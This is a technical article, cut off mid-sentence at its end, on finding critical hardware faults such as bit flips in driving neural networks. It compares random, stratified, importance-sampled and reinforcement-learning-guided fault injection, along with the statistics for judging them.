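# Finding critical faults in safety-critical neural networks by guided fault injection

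## Faults, fault injection and neural perception

Fault injection tests a computer system by breaking part of it on purpose. An engineer corrupts a sensor signal, a variable or a single bit of memory, then checks whether the system stays safe as it runs. The technique is older than the neural networks that now help to steer cars, but these networks give engineers many more places to inject faults. In neural perception, a trained network turns camera images, often together with radar or laser-scanner (LiDAR) data, into estimates of where the lane runs and how far away other vehicles are. The network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which the car's computer multiplies with incoming data many times a second. Any bit that stores part of a weight can flip from 0 to 1 or back. Most flips make no difference to how the car drives, but a few could cause a collision, and the research problem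 is to find those few without testing every possible flip.

The basic vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a flipped bit or a stuck sensor. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as a distance estimate of 90 metres when the car ahead is 50 metres away. A failure is wrong external behaviour, such as speeding up when the car should brake. The failure of one component acts as a fault for the next component that depends on it. For a car, it is simplest to reserve "failure" for the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

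A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to an accident, such as too short a gap to the car ahead. Studies define hazards differently. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested two complete driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, and counted a hazard when the car came within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or left its lane. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. It counted a breach of the safe following distance or a lane departure as a hazard, and recorded collisions separately. A critical fault is one that violates the safety condition a study has set, so which faults are critical depends on that condition.

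### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage a bit flip can do depends first on the number format. The common 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. With exponent field *e* and fraction *f*, an ordinary number has the value ±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127). For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 254 and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38, whereas flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight to only 0.50000006.

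The effect of a bit flip depends on the original value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity, while flipping it in 2.0 gives zero, which is a far milder change for many networks. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ResNet8, a small image classifier. They flipped one chosen bit in 65,536 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for a particular image. Accuracy dropped sharply for some ranges of the original value and hardly changed for others.

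Faults in exponent bits cause most of the harm in this format. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) forced single weight bits to a fixed value in a digit classifier and in the object detector YOLO. They classed a fault in the digit classifier as unsafe if it changed the answer or shifted the confidence score by more than 5%. A fault in YOLO was unsafe if it changed the number of objects detected, changed a label or clearly displaced a box. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. The result rests on 37 digit images and seven photographs, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the format.

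Networks for small or fast hardware often store weights as 8-bit integers, each multiplied by a common scale factor. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping the top bit of 5 (00000101) gives −123 (10000101). This is a serious change, but no single flip can change the stored integer by more than 128, whereas one flip in a floating-point weight can make it large enough to outweigh everything else in a layer.

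### From the weight to the wheels

Suppose the flipped weight is in the camera network of a car following another at 50 metres. Masking, where an error disappears before it affects the system's behaviour, can happen at every stage from here on.

A fault can first be masked inside the network. If a corrupted weight is multiplied by an activation of zero, the product is still zero. Many layers also replace negative values with zero or keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, which can remove a small error. Classifiers tolerate small changes in their output too, since a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.85 is still classified as a pedestrian. Driving networks tolerate less. The last layers of Supercombo, OpenPilot's network, compute distances and speeds directly by linear formulas, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such layers cannot absorb a distortion from earlier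 layers. Suppose, then, that the network outputs 90 metres instead of 50.

The next step, sensor fusion, typically uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the other car should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to the more reliable sensor. A radar that still measures 50 metres therefore pulls a wrong estimate back towards that distance. This protection depends on the design. Supercombo fuses camera, radar and GPS data inside the network, so a flipped weight can corrupt the fused result.

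Tracking software then links the estimates over time. A real car does not jump forty metres between two frames, so a single odd value has little influence. But a corrupted weight remains in memory and distorts the estimates frame after frame, and a tracker that receives 90 metres every time will settle on that distance.

The planner uses the tracked distance to choose a path and a speed. Some errors have no further effect because the right decision is the same either way, as when the road is clear for 200 metres and the software computes 240. In our case, the tracked distance indicates room to accelerate that does not exist. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a study of bugs in driving software, gives the same example of a perception error that ends in a collision, where an obstacle seems further away than it is.

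A controller turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands and smooths them. Little remains to stop an error that arises after this smoothing. *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines, describes how corruption can turn a command to slow down into a command to accelerate. But a car is heavy, so a very brief error changes its speed only slightly. An unwanted acceleration of 2 metres per second squared that lasts one thirtieth of a second adds only about 0.07 metres per second.

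Lastly, driving is a closed loop. The car's movement changes what its sensors measure next, so the system can correct its own mistake if it has time. Jha and colleagues corrupted DriveAV's throttle command for 30 frames in a row. The car sped up, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect. In a run with Apollo, the same number of corrupted frames came too late in the scenario for the car to stop, and it ended in an unsafe state.

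Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never cause a failure. Systems contain redundancy, intentional or not, and the erroneous part of the state may go unused or be overwritten. The driving stack has plenty of redundancy and of data that is soon replaced or never used. In 2,400 simulated drives with DriveAV, Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the results of graphics-processor (GPU) instructions, one fault per drive. Only 1.9% of the faults altered the commands to the car, and none made it unsafe. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software, which is easy to notice. The experiment assumed that memory was protected, so it tested only transient errors, and its figures don't cover a weight that stays wrong.

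### Kinds of fault, and how many there are

Engineers sort faults by how long they last. A transient fault is brief, a permanent one stays, and an intermittent one comes and goes, as with a loose connector. The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit remains 0 or 1 whatever the computer writes to it.

These labels describe how long a fault's cause lasts, but the resulting error can last longer. A cosmic ray strikes memory for an instant, but the flipped weight stays flipped until it is rewritten, so Zhao and colleagues treat a transient flip as lasting corruption. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of object detectors, also injects transient flips into weights but removes each one after a single image. The term "transient weight fault" can therefore refer to quite different dangers in different studies.

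A fault space is the set of all faults that a study allows. *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists three dimensions: the type of fault, its location and when it becomes active. If the fault is more than a flipped bit, its value is a fourth dimension. For example, a false radar distance can be wrong by one metre or by fifty.

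Zhao and colleagues put the number of places where a double bit flip could occur in one production driver-assistance system at more than 53 billion. The flip could happen at any of the 6,000 time steps in their one-minute simulated drives, which makes about 3 × 10^14 combinations of place and time for a single drive. Running them one after another, at one minute each, would take about 600 million years.

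Error-correcting memory (ECC) removes part of this fault space. When the computer writes data, the memory system calculates extra check bits from overlapping groups of the data bits. When the computer reads the data back, the memory system repeats the calculation, and the pattern of mismatches gives the position of a flipped bit. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*, a manual for an older release of its automotive software, specifies ten check bits for every 256 bits of data. Nine are enough to locate any single flipped bit, and the tenth allows the system to detect a double flip.

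This kind of error-correcting code (ECC) corrects one flipped bit per protected block and detects two but cannot repair them. If two flips fall in different blocks, the memory corrects both. Three or more in one block can go undetected or trigger a false correction. ECC also needs extra circuitry, which Ruospo and colleagues note may be too much for cheap embedded devices. It protects only stored data. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) observes that conventional ECC covers a GPU's memories but not its arithmetic units.

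### What is not a hardware fault

Ordinary misperception occurs when a network misjudges a scene although its hardware is working, perhaps because training left it poor at recognising a lorry from the side or because the sun is low. The international standard for the safety of car electronics, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with the narrower matter of hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Jha and colleagues discuss a fatal Tesla crash in which the car accelerated after the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the perception software recognised the next vehicle too late. The accepted cause was a design problem, but a hardware fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result, and the crash alone would not show which had occurred.

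Experimenters compare each injected run with a golden run, which is the same test without any fault. If the network misses a pedestrian in both, the fault did not cause the miss. Jha and colleagues ran 50 golden simulations per scenario and observed no hazards. In Zhao and colleagues' golden runs, the car left its lane 1% of the time, so a 1% lane-departure rate under fault injection would not be evidence that the faults had any effect.

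With adversarial images, an attacker alters the input, perhaps by changing a few carefully chosen pixels or putting a sticker on a sign, so that an intact network gives a wrong answer. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) classes such attacks as external. A fault in the computation, by contrast, leaves the image unchanged and alters how it is processed. Attackers can cause hardware faults too. *DeepDyve* (2020), a paper on error detection in neural networks, lists disturbances of the clock or the supply voltage and "rowhammer", in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. A given bit flip has the same effect whatever caused it, but an attacker will look for the most damaging bit to flip, whereas cosmic rays flip bits at random.

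### Where to inject

An experimenter can imitate a fault at several levels, and each choice leaves something out.

| Level | What the experimenter corrupts | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Images, laser points, timestamps, the sensor's position | Everything that goes wrong inside the computer |
| Module output | A finished estimate or command, such as a distance or the throttle | Whether any physical fault would produce that value |
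| Weight or activation | Bits of the network's stored or intermediate numbers | How the chip actually carries out the calculation |
| Processor instruction | The result of one executed instruction | Masking in the circuits underneath |
| Physical chip | Nothing by hand; a particle beam strikes the running hardware | Control over which bit flips, and when |

Some test rigs inject faults at more than one level. *FaultGene* (2026) delays and misaligns sensor data and flips bits in processor registers while driving software runs on real hardware in a simulated world. Studies that alter module outputs use the term "fault" somewhat loosely. A false distance written directly into a variable is strictly an error with no stated cause, but Jha and colleagues, like many others, call it a fault.

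Injection into weights and activations is popular because it is quick and needs no particular chip, but it is less accurate than simulating the hardware. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a detailed circuit simulation of a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add units found in many AI chips. A bit flip in one register of the grid can corrupt several outputs or disappear before reaching any. Across ten image classifiers, software-only injection changed the predicted label in 2.98% of trials on average, compared with 0.55% for injection into the simulated circuit.

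The ratio ranged from 1.6 for one network to about 11 for another, so dividing a software-level figure by five does not reliably convert it into a hardware-level one. The right divisor depends on the network, and software-level figures cannot safely be used to rank networks either.

Detailed hardware simulation is slow, however. Tonetto and colleagues needed 75 minutes to simulate a whole chip with an 8 × 8 grid running the first layer of one network, but only six seconds with their method that simulates just the grid. Radiation tests are the most realistic, but they require a special facility and the finished device, and according to Bires and colleagues they are hard to repeat flexibly. A search that has to inject a chosen fault at a chosen moment therefore works mostly in software.

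### Ways of choosing faults

Exhaustive injection tries every fault in the space, so its result is certain, but it is feasible only for small cases. Bires and colleagues did this for the activations of ResNet8, while Tonetto and colleagues cite more than 17 million runs, or months of computing, for the slightly larger ResNet-20. Random injection draws faults by chance, usually with equal probability. It gives a fair estimate of how often faults matter, but a sample small enough to run can easily miss the rare critical ones.

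Guided injection uses earlier results, gradients or a model of the system to decide which faults to try next. Its hit rate measures how well the search selects critical faults and is not an estimate of risk. Even if 80 of 100 selected faults prove critical, critical faults may be a tiny share of the whole fault space. The main forms of guidance are reinforcement learning, gradients, evolutionary search and Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models of how the parts of the driving system influence one another.

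A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that improves its choices by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In fault injection, the observation might be the car's speed and the gap ahead, the action a false offset on the radar signal, and the reward a measure of how close the car has come to breaking a safety rule. The agent accounts for later rewards because it values a state *s* by the Bellman equation, *v*(*s*) = E[*R* + *γv*(*s′*)], where E denotes the expected value, *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and *γ* is a discount factor, normally between 0 and 1. It can therefore learn to increase the measured gap slightly now so that the car has no room to brake some seconds later. Training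 takes many simulated drives, and a poorly chosen reward will train the agent to produce the wrong behaviour.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the network's output error changes when that weight changes slightly. A single backward calculation through the network yields all of them. For a weight *w* with slope *g*, a small change Δ*w* alters the error by roughly *g*Δ*w*. Zhao and colleagues score each weight by (*gw*)², the square of the estimated change in error if the weight became zero. A flipped sign bit changes *w* by −2*w*, so the same ranking works for sign flips. The estimate fails for exponent flips, because a slope measured at 0.5 gives no useful information about the error at 1.7 × 10^38. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to shortlist weights, then flip the candidate bits and measure the effect. The method also requires access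 to the network's inner values, and it covers only the network, not the brakes or the traffic.

Evolutionary search works without gradients or access to the system's internals. It starts with a population of candidate faults, each written as a list of settings such as start time, duration and strength. A simulation gives each candidate a fitness score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, where a smaller distance means a fitter candidate. The program keeps the better candidates, mixes their settings (crossover), changes a few at random (mutation) and scores the new generation. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, the best-known type of evolutionary search, to search the settings of camera and LiDAR faults in Apollo. Every score requires a simulated drive, and the population can converge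 on the first weakness found, so many of the successful faults may be the same fault with slightly different settings.

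## What random sampling can and cannot find

Random fault injection is good for estimating how often a fault leads to failure, which supports claims such as "about 1% of weight faults make this classifier wrong". Engineers also inject faults to find the particular ones that cause failure, so that designers know which weights to protect, but random injection is bad at this.

The image classifier ResNet-20 is small enough to test exhaustively. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) forced every bit of every weight to 0 and to 1 in turn. They ran 10,000 test images for each of the 17,174,144 faults, which took about 37 days. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, reports that 1.16% of the faults, or about 199,000,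 caused wrong predictions. A random sample of 16,625 faults would contain about 193 of these, which is plenty to estimate the rate but only 0.1% of the 199,000. On average, the recall of random sampling equals the share of the fault space that it tests.

### How many injections an estimate needs

The usual formula for the sample size comes from Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, who objected that experimenters injected random faults without ever stating how far to trust the results:

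*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) / (*t*²*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *n* is the number of faults to inject, *N* is the size of the fault space and *p* is the share of faults that are critical. The margin of error *e* is the largest acceptable gap between the estimate and the true share. The constant *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. At 95% confidence, about 95% of repeated samples would give an estimate within *e* of the true share.

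The formula comes from setting *t* standard deviations of the measured share equal to *e* and solving for *n*. Over many samples of *n* faults, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) times √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). The second factor is a correction because the engineer never draws the same fault twice.

*p* is unknown before the campaign, so engineers usually set it to 0.5, which maximizes *p*(1 − *p*) and therefore the sample size. With a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² is 9,604, and *n* approaches this number as *N* grows. A space of 10,000 faults needs about 4,900 injections, and a space of a million needs about 9,500. Even the 53 billion sites that Zhao and colleagues counted need no more than 9,604.

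The margin of error in a random sample can be much larger than the rate of critical faults. Suppose that 0.1% of faults are critical. An estimate guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.1%, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from no critical faults or from a rate ten times as high. Ruospo and colleagues point out that with the common margin of five points, an estimate of 0.16% is compatible with any rate from 0 to 5.16%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 53 million critical sites out of 53 billion.

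The planned margin is a worst case, however, and the engineer can recompute it afterwards from the measured share of faults that are critical. At a true rate of 0.1%, 9,604 injections yield about ten critical faults and a recomputed margin of about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate is rough but usable. To estimate a true rate *p* to within a tenth of its value, the engineer needs about 384/*p* injections, or 384,000 for a rate of 0.1% and 384 million for a rate of one in a million.

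### The chance of missing every critical fault

If a randomly drawn fault is critical with probability *p*, then *n* independent draws all miss the critical faults with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, an engineer needs about 3/*p* injections for a 95% chance of finding at least one critical fault.

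| Share of critical faults | Expected hits in 9,604 injections | Chance that all 9,604 miss | Injections for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | practically zero | 300 |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 0.007% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.96 | 38% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.096 | 91% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0096 | 99% | 3 million |

Three million simulated drives of one minute each would take nearly six years on one machine and might find only one critical fault. When critical faults are very rare, the 3/*p* rule overestimates the number of tests needed because it ignores the size of the space. If exactly one of the possible faults is critical, the rule gives three times as many tests as there are possible faults, but an engineer who never repeats a test has a 95% chance of finding the critical fault after testing 95% of them.

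By the same arithmetic, if *n* random injections produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 9,604 injections without a failure, that upper limit is 0.03%, or about 16 million critical sites out of 53 billion. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, none of the 2,400 random GPU faults made DriveAV unsafe, but the hazard rate could still be as high as about 0.12%.

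### Sampling in groups and in rounds

A rate for the whole network is weak evidence about its parts. ResNet-20's first layer has only 27,648 of the 17 million faults, so a uniform sample of 16,625 includes about 27 from that layer. With 27 tests, the margin of error for the layer can reach 25 percentage points at 99% confidence. Ruospo and colleagues (2023) therefore warn against using one network-wide sample to identify the weakest layer or bit, which other researchers had done.

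Their remedy was stratified sampling, which divides the fault space into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. Achieving a one-point margin of error for every layer of ResNet-20 took 307,650 injections. Achieving the same margin for every bit position within every layer took almost 4.9 million, more than a quarter of the whole fault space. They then replaced the cautious *p* = 0.5 with a guess for each bit position, based on how far flipping that bit moves the weights on average, and the total dropped to 207,837. A guess that is far too low would leave a bit position with too few tests. In this case, a check against the exhaustive results showed that the estimates for the layers stayed within the planned margin.

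Iterative sampling estimates *p* from the campaign's own results. In one example, Ruospo and colleagues began with *p* = 0.5 and a margin of five percentage points, which required 670 injections. They put the measured rate of 1.32% into the formula, injected another 206 faults and reached an estimate of 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, against a true value of 1.16%. Over ten repeats, they needed 980 injections on average, compared with 16,625 under the one-step formula. For a margin of 0.01 points, the iterative method still required 5.3 million injections, almost a third of the fault space.

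This saving depends on the first round finding at least one critical fault. If it finds none, the measured share and the recomputed margin are both zero, and the procedure stops. With 670 injections and a true rate of 0.1%, there is about an even chance of this happening. The zero margin is an artefact of the formula, since 670 injections without a critical fault are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.45%. Ruospo and colleagues do not present the method as a search, and write that its purpose is not to find all critical faults.

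With strata, an engineer can also sample very unevenly and still get an unbiased estimate of the critical-fault rate. Suppose 1% of a fault space looks suspicious, a tenth of these suspicious faults are critical, and no other fault is. The true rate is 0.1%. A uniform sample of 1,000 finds one critical fault on average and has a 37% chance of finding none. If the engineer instead puts 500 tests in each group, about 50 will prove critical. The raw hit rate of 5% is fifty times too high, but the engineer can correct it by weighting each group's rate by its known share of the fault space: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%.

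The ordinary faults still matter to the result. Even though 500 tests found no critical faults among them, the critical fault rate in this group could still be as high as 0.6%, several times the estimated total. An engineer would need evidence beyond those tests to be sure that the ordinary group is harmless.

TreeFI, which Bires and colleagues published in September 2026, defines its strata by the values inside the network, because a bit flip's effect depends on the original value. The method records the values that each layer produces on fault-free images. For each layer and bit position, a regression tree then splits the range of values at the points where the size of the change caused by a flip shifts most. This gives at most about 15 intervals and requires no injections. A formula converts the typical size of the change in each interval into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. The number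 of injections in an interval is proportional to *W*√(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *W* is the share of values that fall in it. The method then multiplies each interval's measured failure rate by *W* and adds the results.

The square root is largest at *r* = 0.5 and zero at *r* = 1. An interval where almost every flip is expected to do harm therefore receives few injections, because a handful of tests is enough to measure a rate near 100%. A search for critical faults would concentrate on that interval instead.

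Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8 activations, where they could inject all 9,437,184 faults. They counted a fault as a failure if it changed the classifier's top prediction. They aimed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence and ran 15 campaigns with different random seeds. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. An earlier method that adjusts its sample to each bit position needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and an iterative method needed 979,021 injections and nine and a half hours. All three stayed within the margin, and TreeFI had the smallest error in the most fault-prone layers. Compared with the bit-based method, TreeFI reduced injections by an average factor of 44.9 for activations, with a maximum of 72.1, and by 11.2 for weights.

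These comparisons used strong statistical baselines rather than plain random injection, which makes the savings more impressive. The larger networks had no exhaustive result to check against, however, so the evidence there is that the methods agreed with one another. Some of the gain in accuracy came from the weighting alone. On one larger network, the older method's results matched TreeFI's once the researchers weighted them the same way. When the researchers tuned the risk score to concentrate injections on very few intervals, most settings missed the one-point target. That target is too coarse for rare faults, whichever method meets it.

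### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single faults. The engineer gives each fault *x* its own probability *q*(*x*) of being drawn, with higher values for faults that seem more likely to matter. Let π(*x*) be the fault's probability in the population of interest, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the fault proves critical and 0 if not. The estimated rate is then

(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) π(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

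where the sum runs over the *n* faults drawn. A fault that the engineer draws ten times too often counts one tenth as much, so the two effects cancel and the expected value is the true rate. This works only if every critical fault has some chance of being drawn.

However, the estimate is less stable if the guesses are poor. In the example above, an ordinary fault has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or about 2. If one of the 1,000 tests revealed a critical fault in the ordinary group, the estimate would jump from 0.1% to 0.3%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to language models, warns that variance is high when a few failures have most of the weight, and that reweighting cannot account for failures the sample never produced. A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the faults uniformly. If that share is 10% and the true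 population is uniform, no fault can have a weight above 10.

Hardware faults may not be spread evenly across a network's weights. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) studied bit flips in the flip-flops of AI chips, the small circuits that hold numbers during a calculation. The longer a number stays in a flip-flop, the more likely it is to be hit. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to receive a fault as one in the twelfth. A finding that 1% of weight faults are critical therefore means that 1% of the faults a chip suffers will be critical only if each weight is equally likely to be struck.

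Tyagi and colleagues set out to estimate the average accuracy of a network after one such fault. They calculated each fault's probability from the chip's layout and the network's structure, and confirmed these probabilities against more than 2.6 billion simulated faults at circuit level. They then compared several ways of sampling faults. With uniform sampling, the estimated accuracy of three larger networks was above 100% even after several thousand samples, because a few results with huge weights dominated the average. Sampling in proportion to the fault probabilities reached the reference value much sooner, and roughly accounting for the importance of each bit position made it faster still. For the larger networks, the reference value came from a fixed subset of 500,000 faults, because testing billions was impractical.

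In *ISimDL*, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) used "importance sampling" to mean something closer to a search. Their program uses gradients to score each weight or neuron output, and then each bit within it, and draws faults in proportion to the scores. They tested it on the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18, each trained once on everyday objects and once on traffic signs. They counted a fault as critical if it lowered accuracy by more than a set threshold, such as five percentage points. They ran every configuration with five random seeds for 24 hours each, or about 10,000 faults per run.

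In its best setting for weight faults, ISimDL had 15 times the precision of uniform sampling. Its highest reported precision was 59.4%, reached in fewer than 100 injections. This was an early, small-scale demonstration that gradients can help find critical faults, but much of the gain came from the choice of bit. On ResNet18, precision remained poor when ISimDL chose weights carefully but bits at random. On VGG11, a simple rule that made each bit twice as likely to be chosen as the bit below it did better than the gradients.

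Uniform sampling is easy to beat here. If only the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight could do harm, always flipping that bit would be 32 times as precise as choosing bits uniformly, without any gradients or search. A 15-fold improvement over uniform sampling therefore does not, on its own, show that a search uses any information beyond the number format.

Colucci and colleagues report the share of selected faults that were critical without weighting for each fault's probability of selection, so their results contain no failure rate. Those probabilities are available in the program, and a rate could be computed from them. They also claim 100% recall, which the method would reach if it ran long enough to cover the whole space. Uniform sampling would also reach 100% recall by covering the whole space.

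Their last experiment suggests why a list of critical faults can be valuable without a rate. They trained a small classifier of clothing images while injecting five faults, chosen either by ISimDL or at random. With the five ISimDL faults injected, the network trained on random faults still fell from about 90.6% accuracy to 83.1%. The network trained on the ISimDL faults kept 90.1%, but it was tested on the same five faults it had trained on, so this result is little evidence of its resistance to others.

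### Why a search for damage gives no failure rate

Reweighting requires the probability that the method would have tried each fault. This probability is not available for a genetic algorithm or a reinforcement-learning agent, because the faults it tries depend on the results of its earlier runs. Such a method may also have no chance of reaching some regions of the fault space. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes the same problem in fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. When earlier results steer later tests, the tests are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the standard statistics do not apply.

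Ecologists face a similar problem when they find a rare plant and then search the surrounding ground more closely. They correct for it with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability that the survey would include it. They can calculate these probabilities because they fix the rule for extending the survey in advance. Böhme proposes developing such corrections for guided testing, but a search that only maximises damage would have to record or reconstruct these probabilities.

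Without that correction, a guided search that finds no critical faults supports no conclusion about the faults it did not test. Böhme cites the computer scientist John Rushby's argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical loads because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave well in one state and fail in the next. Bit flips are an extreme case, since flipping one exponent bit may be harmless while flipping the one beside it is disastrous. A random sample supports conclusions about untested faults even without smoothness, because the tested faults were selected by chance. A guided search loses this basis because it does not select faults purely by chance.

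Guided searches can also make a system look safer than it is. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that use feedback from the program to create new inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular bug as it learns from that feedback. Estimators designed for unguided testing don't account for this change, so they substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) found that this bias is greatest at the start of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

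Even a sound estimate covers only the failures that the test can recognise and the inputs that the tool can generate, as Böhme notes. In fault injection, a campaign that flips single bits in weights gives no assurance about double flips or stuck sensors. A campaign that checks only for collisions will miss a car that drifts out of its lane.

### What makes a comparison fair

Random injection remains the natural baseline for a guided search, but beating it can mean little if the comparison is uneven. Both methods should draw from the same fault space and use the same definition of a critical fault. If the guided search may add 50 metres to a radar distance and the random one only five, the result reflects the size of the faults rather than the quality of the search. Colucci and colleagues ran into a similar mismatch when they compared ISimDL's precision with figures from two other papers.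 One, by Jha and colleagues, studied complete driving systems, where a critical fault endangers a car rather than only lowering a classifier's accuracy.

A comparison between guided search and random injection has to include the drives used for training and tuning. Suppose a search trains for 5,000 simulated drives and then causes hazards in half of its test drives, while random injection causes them in 2%. After 100 test drives, the search has found 50 hazards, whereas random injection would have found 102 in the same total of 5,100 drives. The search catches up after about 208 test drives and has found far more hazards after 1,000, so the better method depends on how many test drives the engineer will run. Any hazards the search finds during training should also count towards its total. If the search needs new training for every road or software version, the training drives have to be counted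 each time.

Repeated runs matter because a single search can succeed by luck. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) distinguishes the variance of a single run from the variance of an average over n runs, which is n times smaller. The average over many runs shows which method is better overall, but an engineer with time for only one run also needs to know how much single runs differ. A study should therefore report both the average and the variance of single runs.

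Each distinct fault should count once. A search that flips the same exponent bit at 500 neighbouring time steps and causes 500 collisions has found one weakness. Researchers can define a distinct fault in different ways, for example by weight, layer or type of accident, but they need to state their rule and apply it to both guided search and random sampling. Counting this way often favours random sampling because it spreads its tests widely.

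A fair test also needs a strong non-random baseline. For weights, that might mean always flipping the top exponent bits, or ranking weights by size. For sensor faults in driving, it might mean injecting the largest allowed error whenever the gap to the car ahead is short. If a complicated search cannot beat simple rules like these, its advantage over uniform sampling comes from knowledge that was already available.

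Recall is the hardest to check because the total number of critical faults is unknown. On a small network, researchers can find it by injecting every possible fault. On a larger one, they can compare the guided search with an independent random sample. If random injection finds 40 critical faults and the guided search also found 10 of those, the guided search's recall is about 25%. This method fails for the rarest faults because random injection finds too few of them.

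Another approach borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from those they have seen only once or twice. Suppose 1,000 random injections reveal 12 kinds of failure, six of them once and three of them twice. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests, which gives an estimated chance of 6/1,000, or 0.6%, that the next injection reveals a new kind. A related formula that Böhme gives estimates that 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 kinds remain unseen, so the campaign would have found about two thirds of the 18 kinds.

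Both formulas assume unguided sampling, and even then they can be misleading. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which one test enters a rarely used part of a program and reveals about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good–Turing estimate, which is meant to be an upper bound on a probability, then jumps to more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain something seen only once. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. In a driving system, one fault can disturb distance, speed and lane estimates at the same time, so counting each symptom as a separate discovery would inflate the Good–Turing estimate in the same way.

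## Reinforcement learning on simulated driver-assistance systems

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when the vehicle ahead gets too close. It is a convenient test case for guided fault injection because a computer can simulate a short drive within seconds, and because a single false signal, such as a wrong speed, can cause a collision. A false signal can vary in more ways than a flipped bit. It can start at any moment, change over time and disappear again, so a single drive allows an enormous number of possible sequences. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because the agent chooses each step based on the drive so far.

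### The drive as a learning problem

Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, took a cruise-control model from MathWorks, the company that makes the simulation software Simulink. For the agent, everything apart from the fault injector is the environment: the controller, the car, its sensors, the road and the other traffic. One simulated drive is an episode, and the same cycle repeats throughout it:

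1. The agent reads a few signals that describe the situation, in this case the gap to the car ahead and the acceleration.
2. It sets the value of the fault and the time at which the fault becomes active.
3. The injector replaces the true signal with that value, the controller responds, and the simulation moves forward one step.
4. The agent receives a reward, which grows as the car gets closer to an accident.

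Moradi and colleagues used the reward

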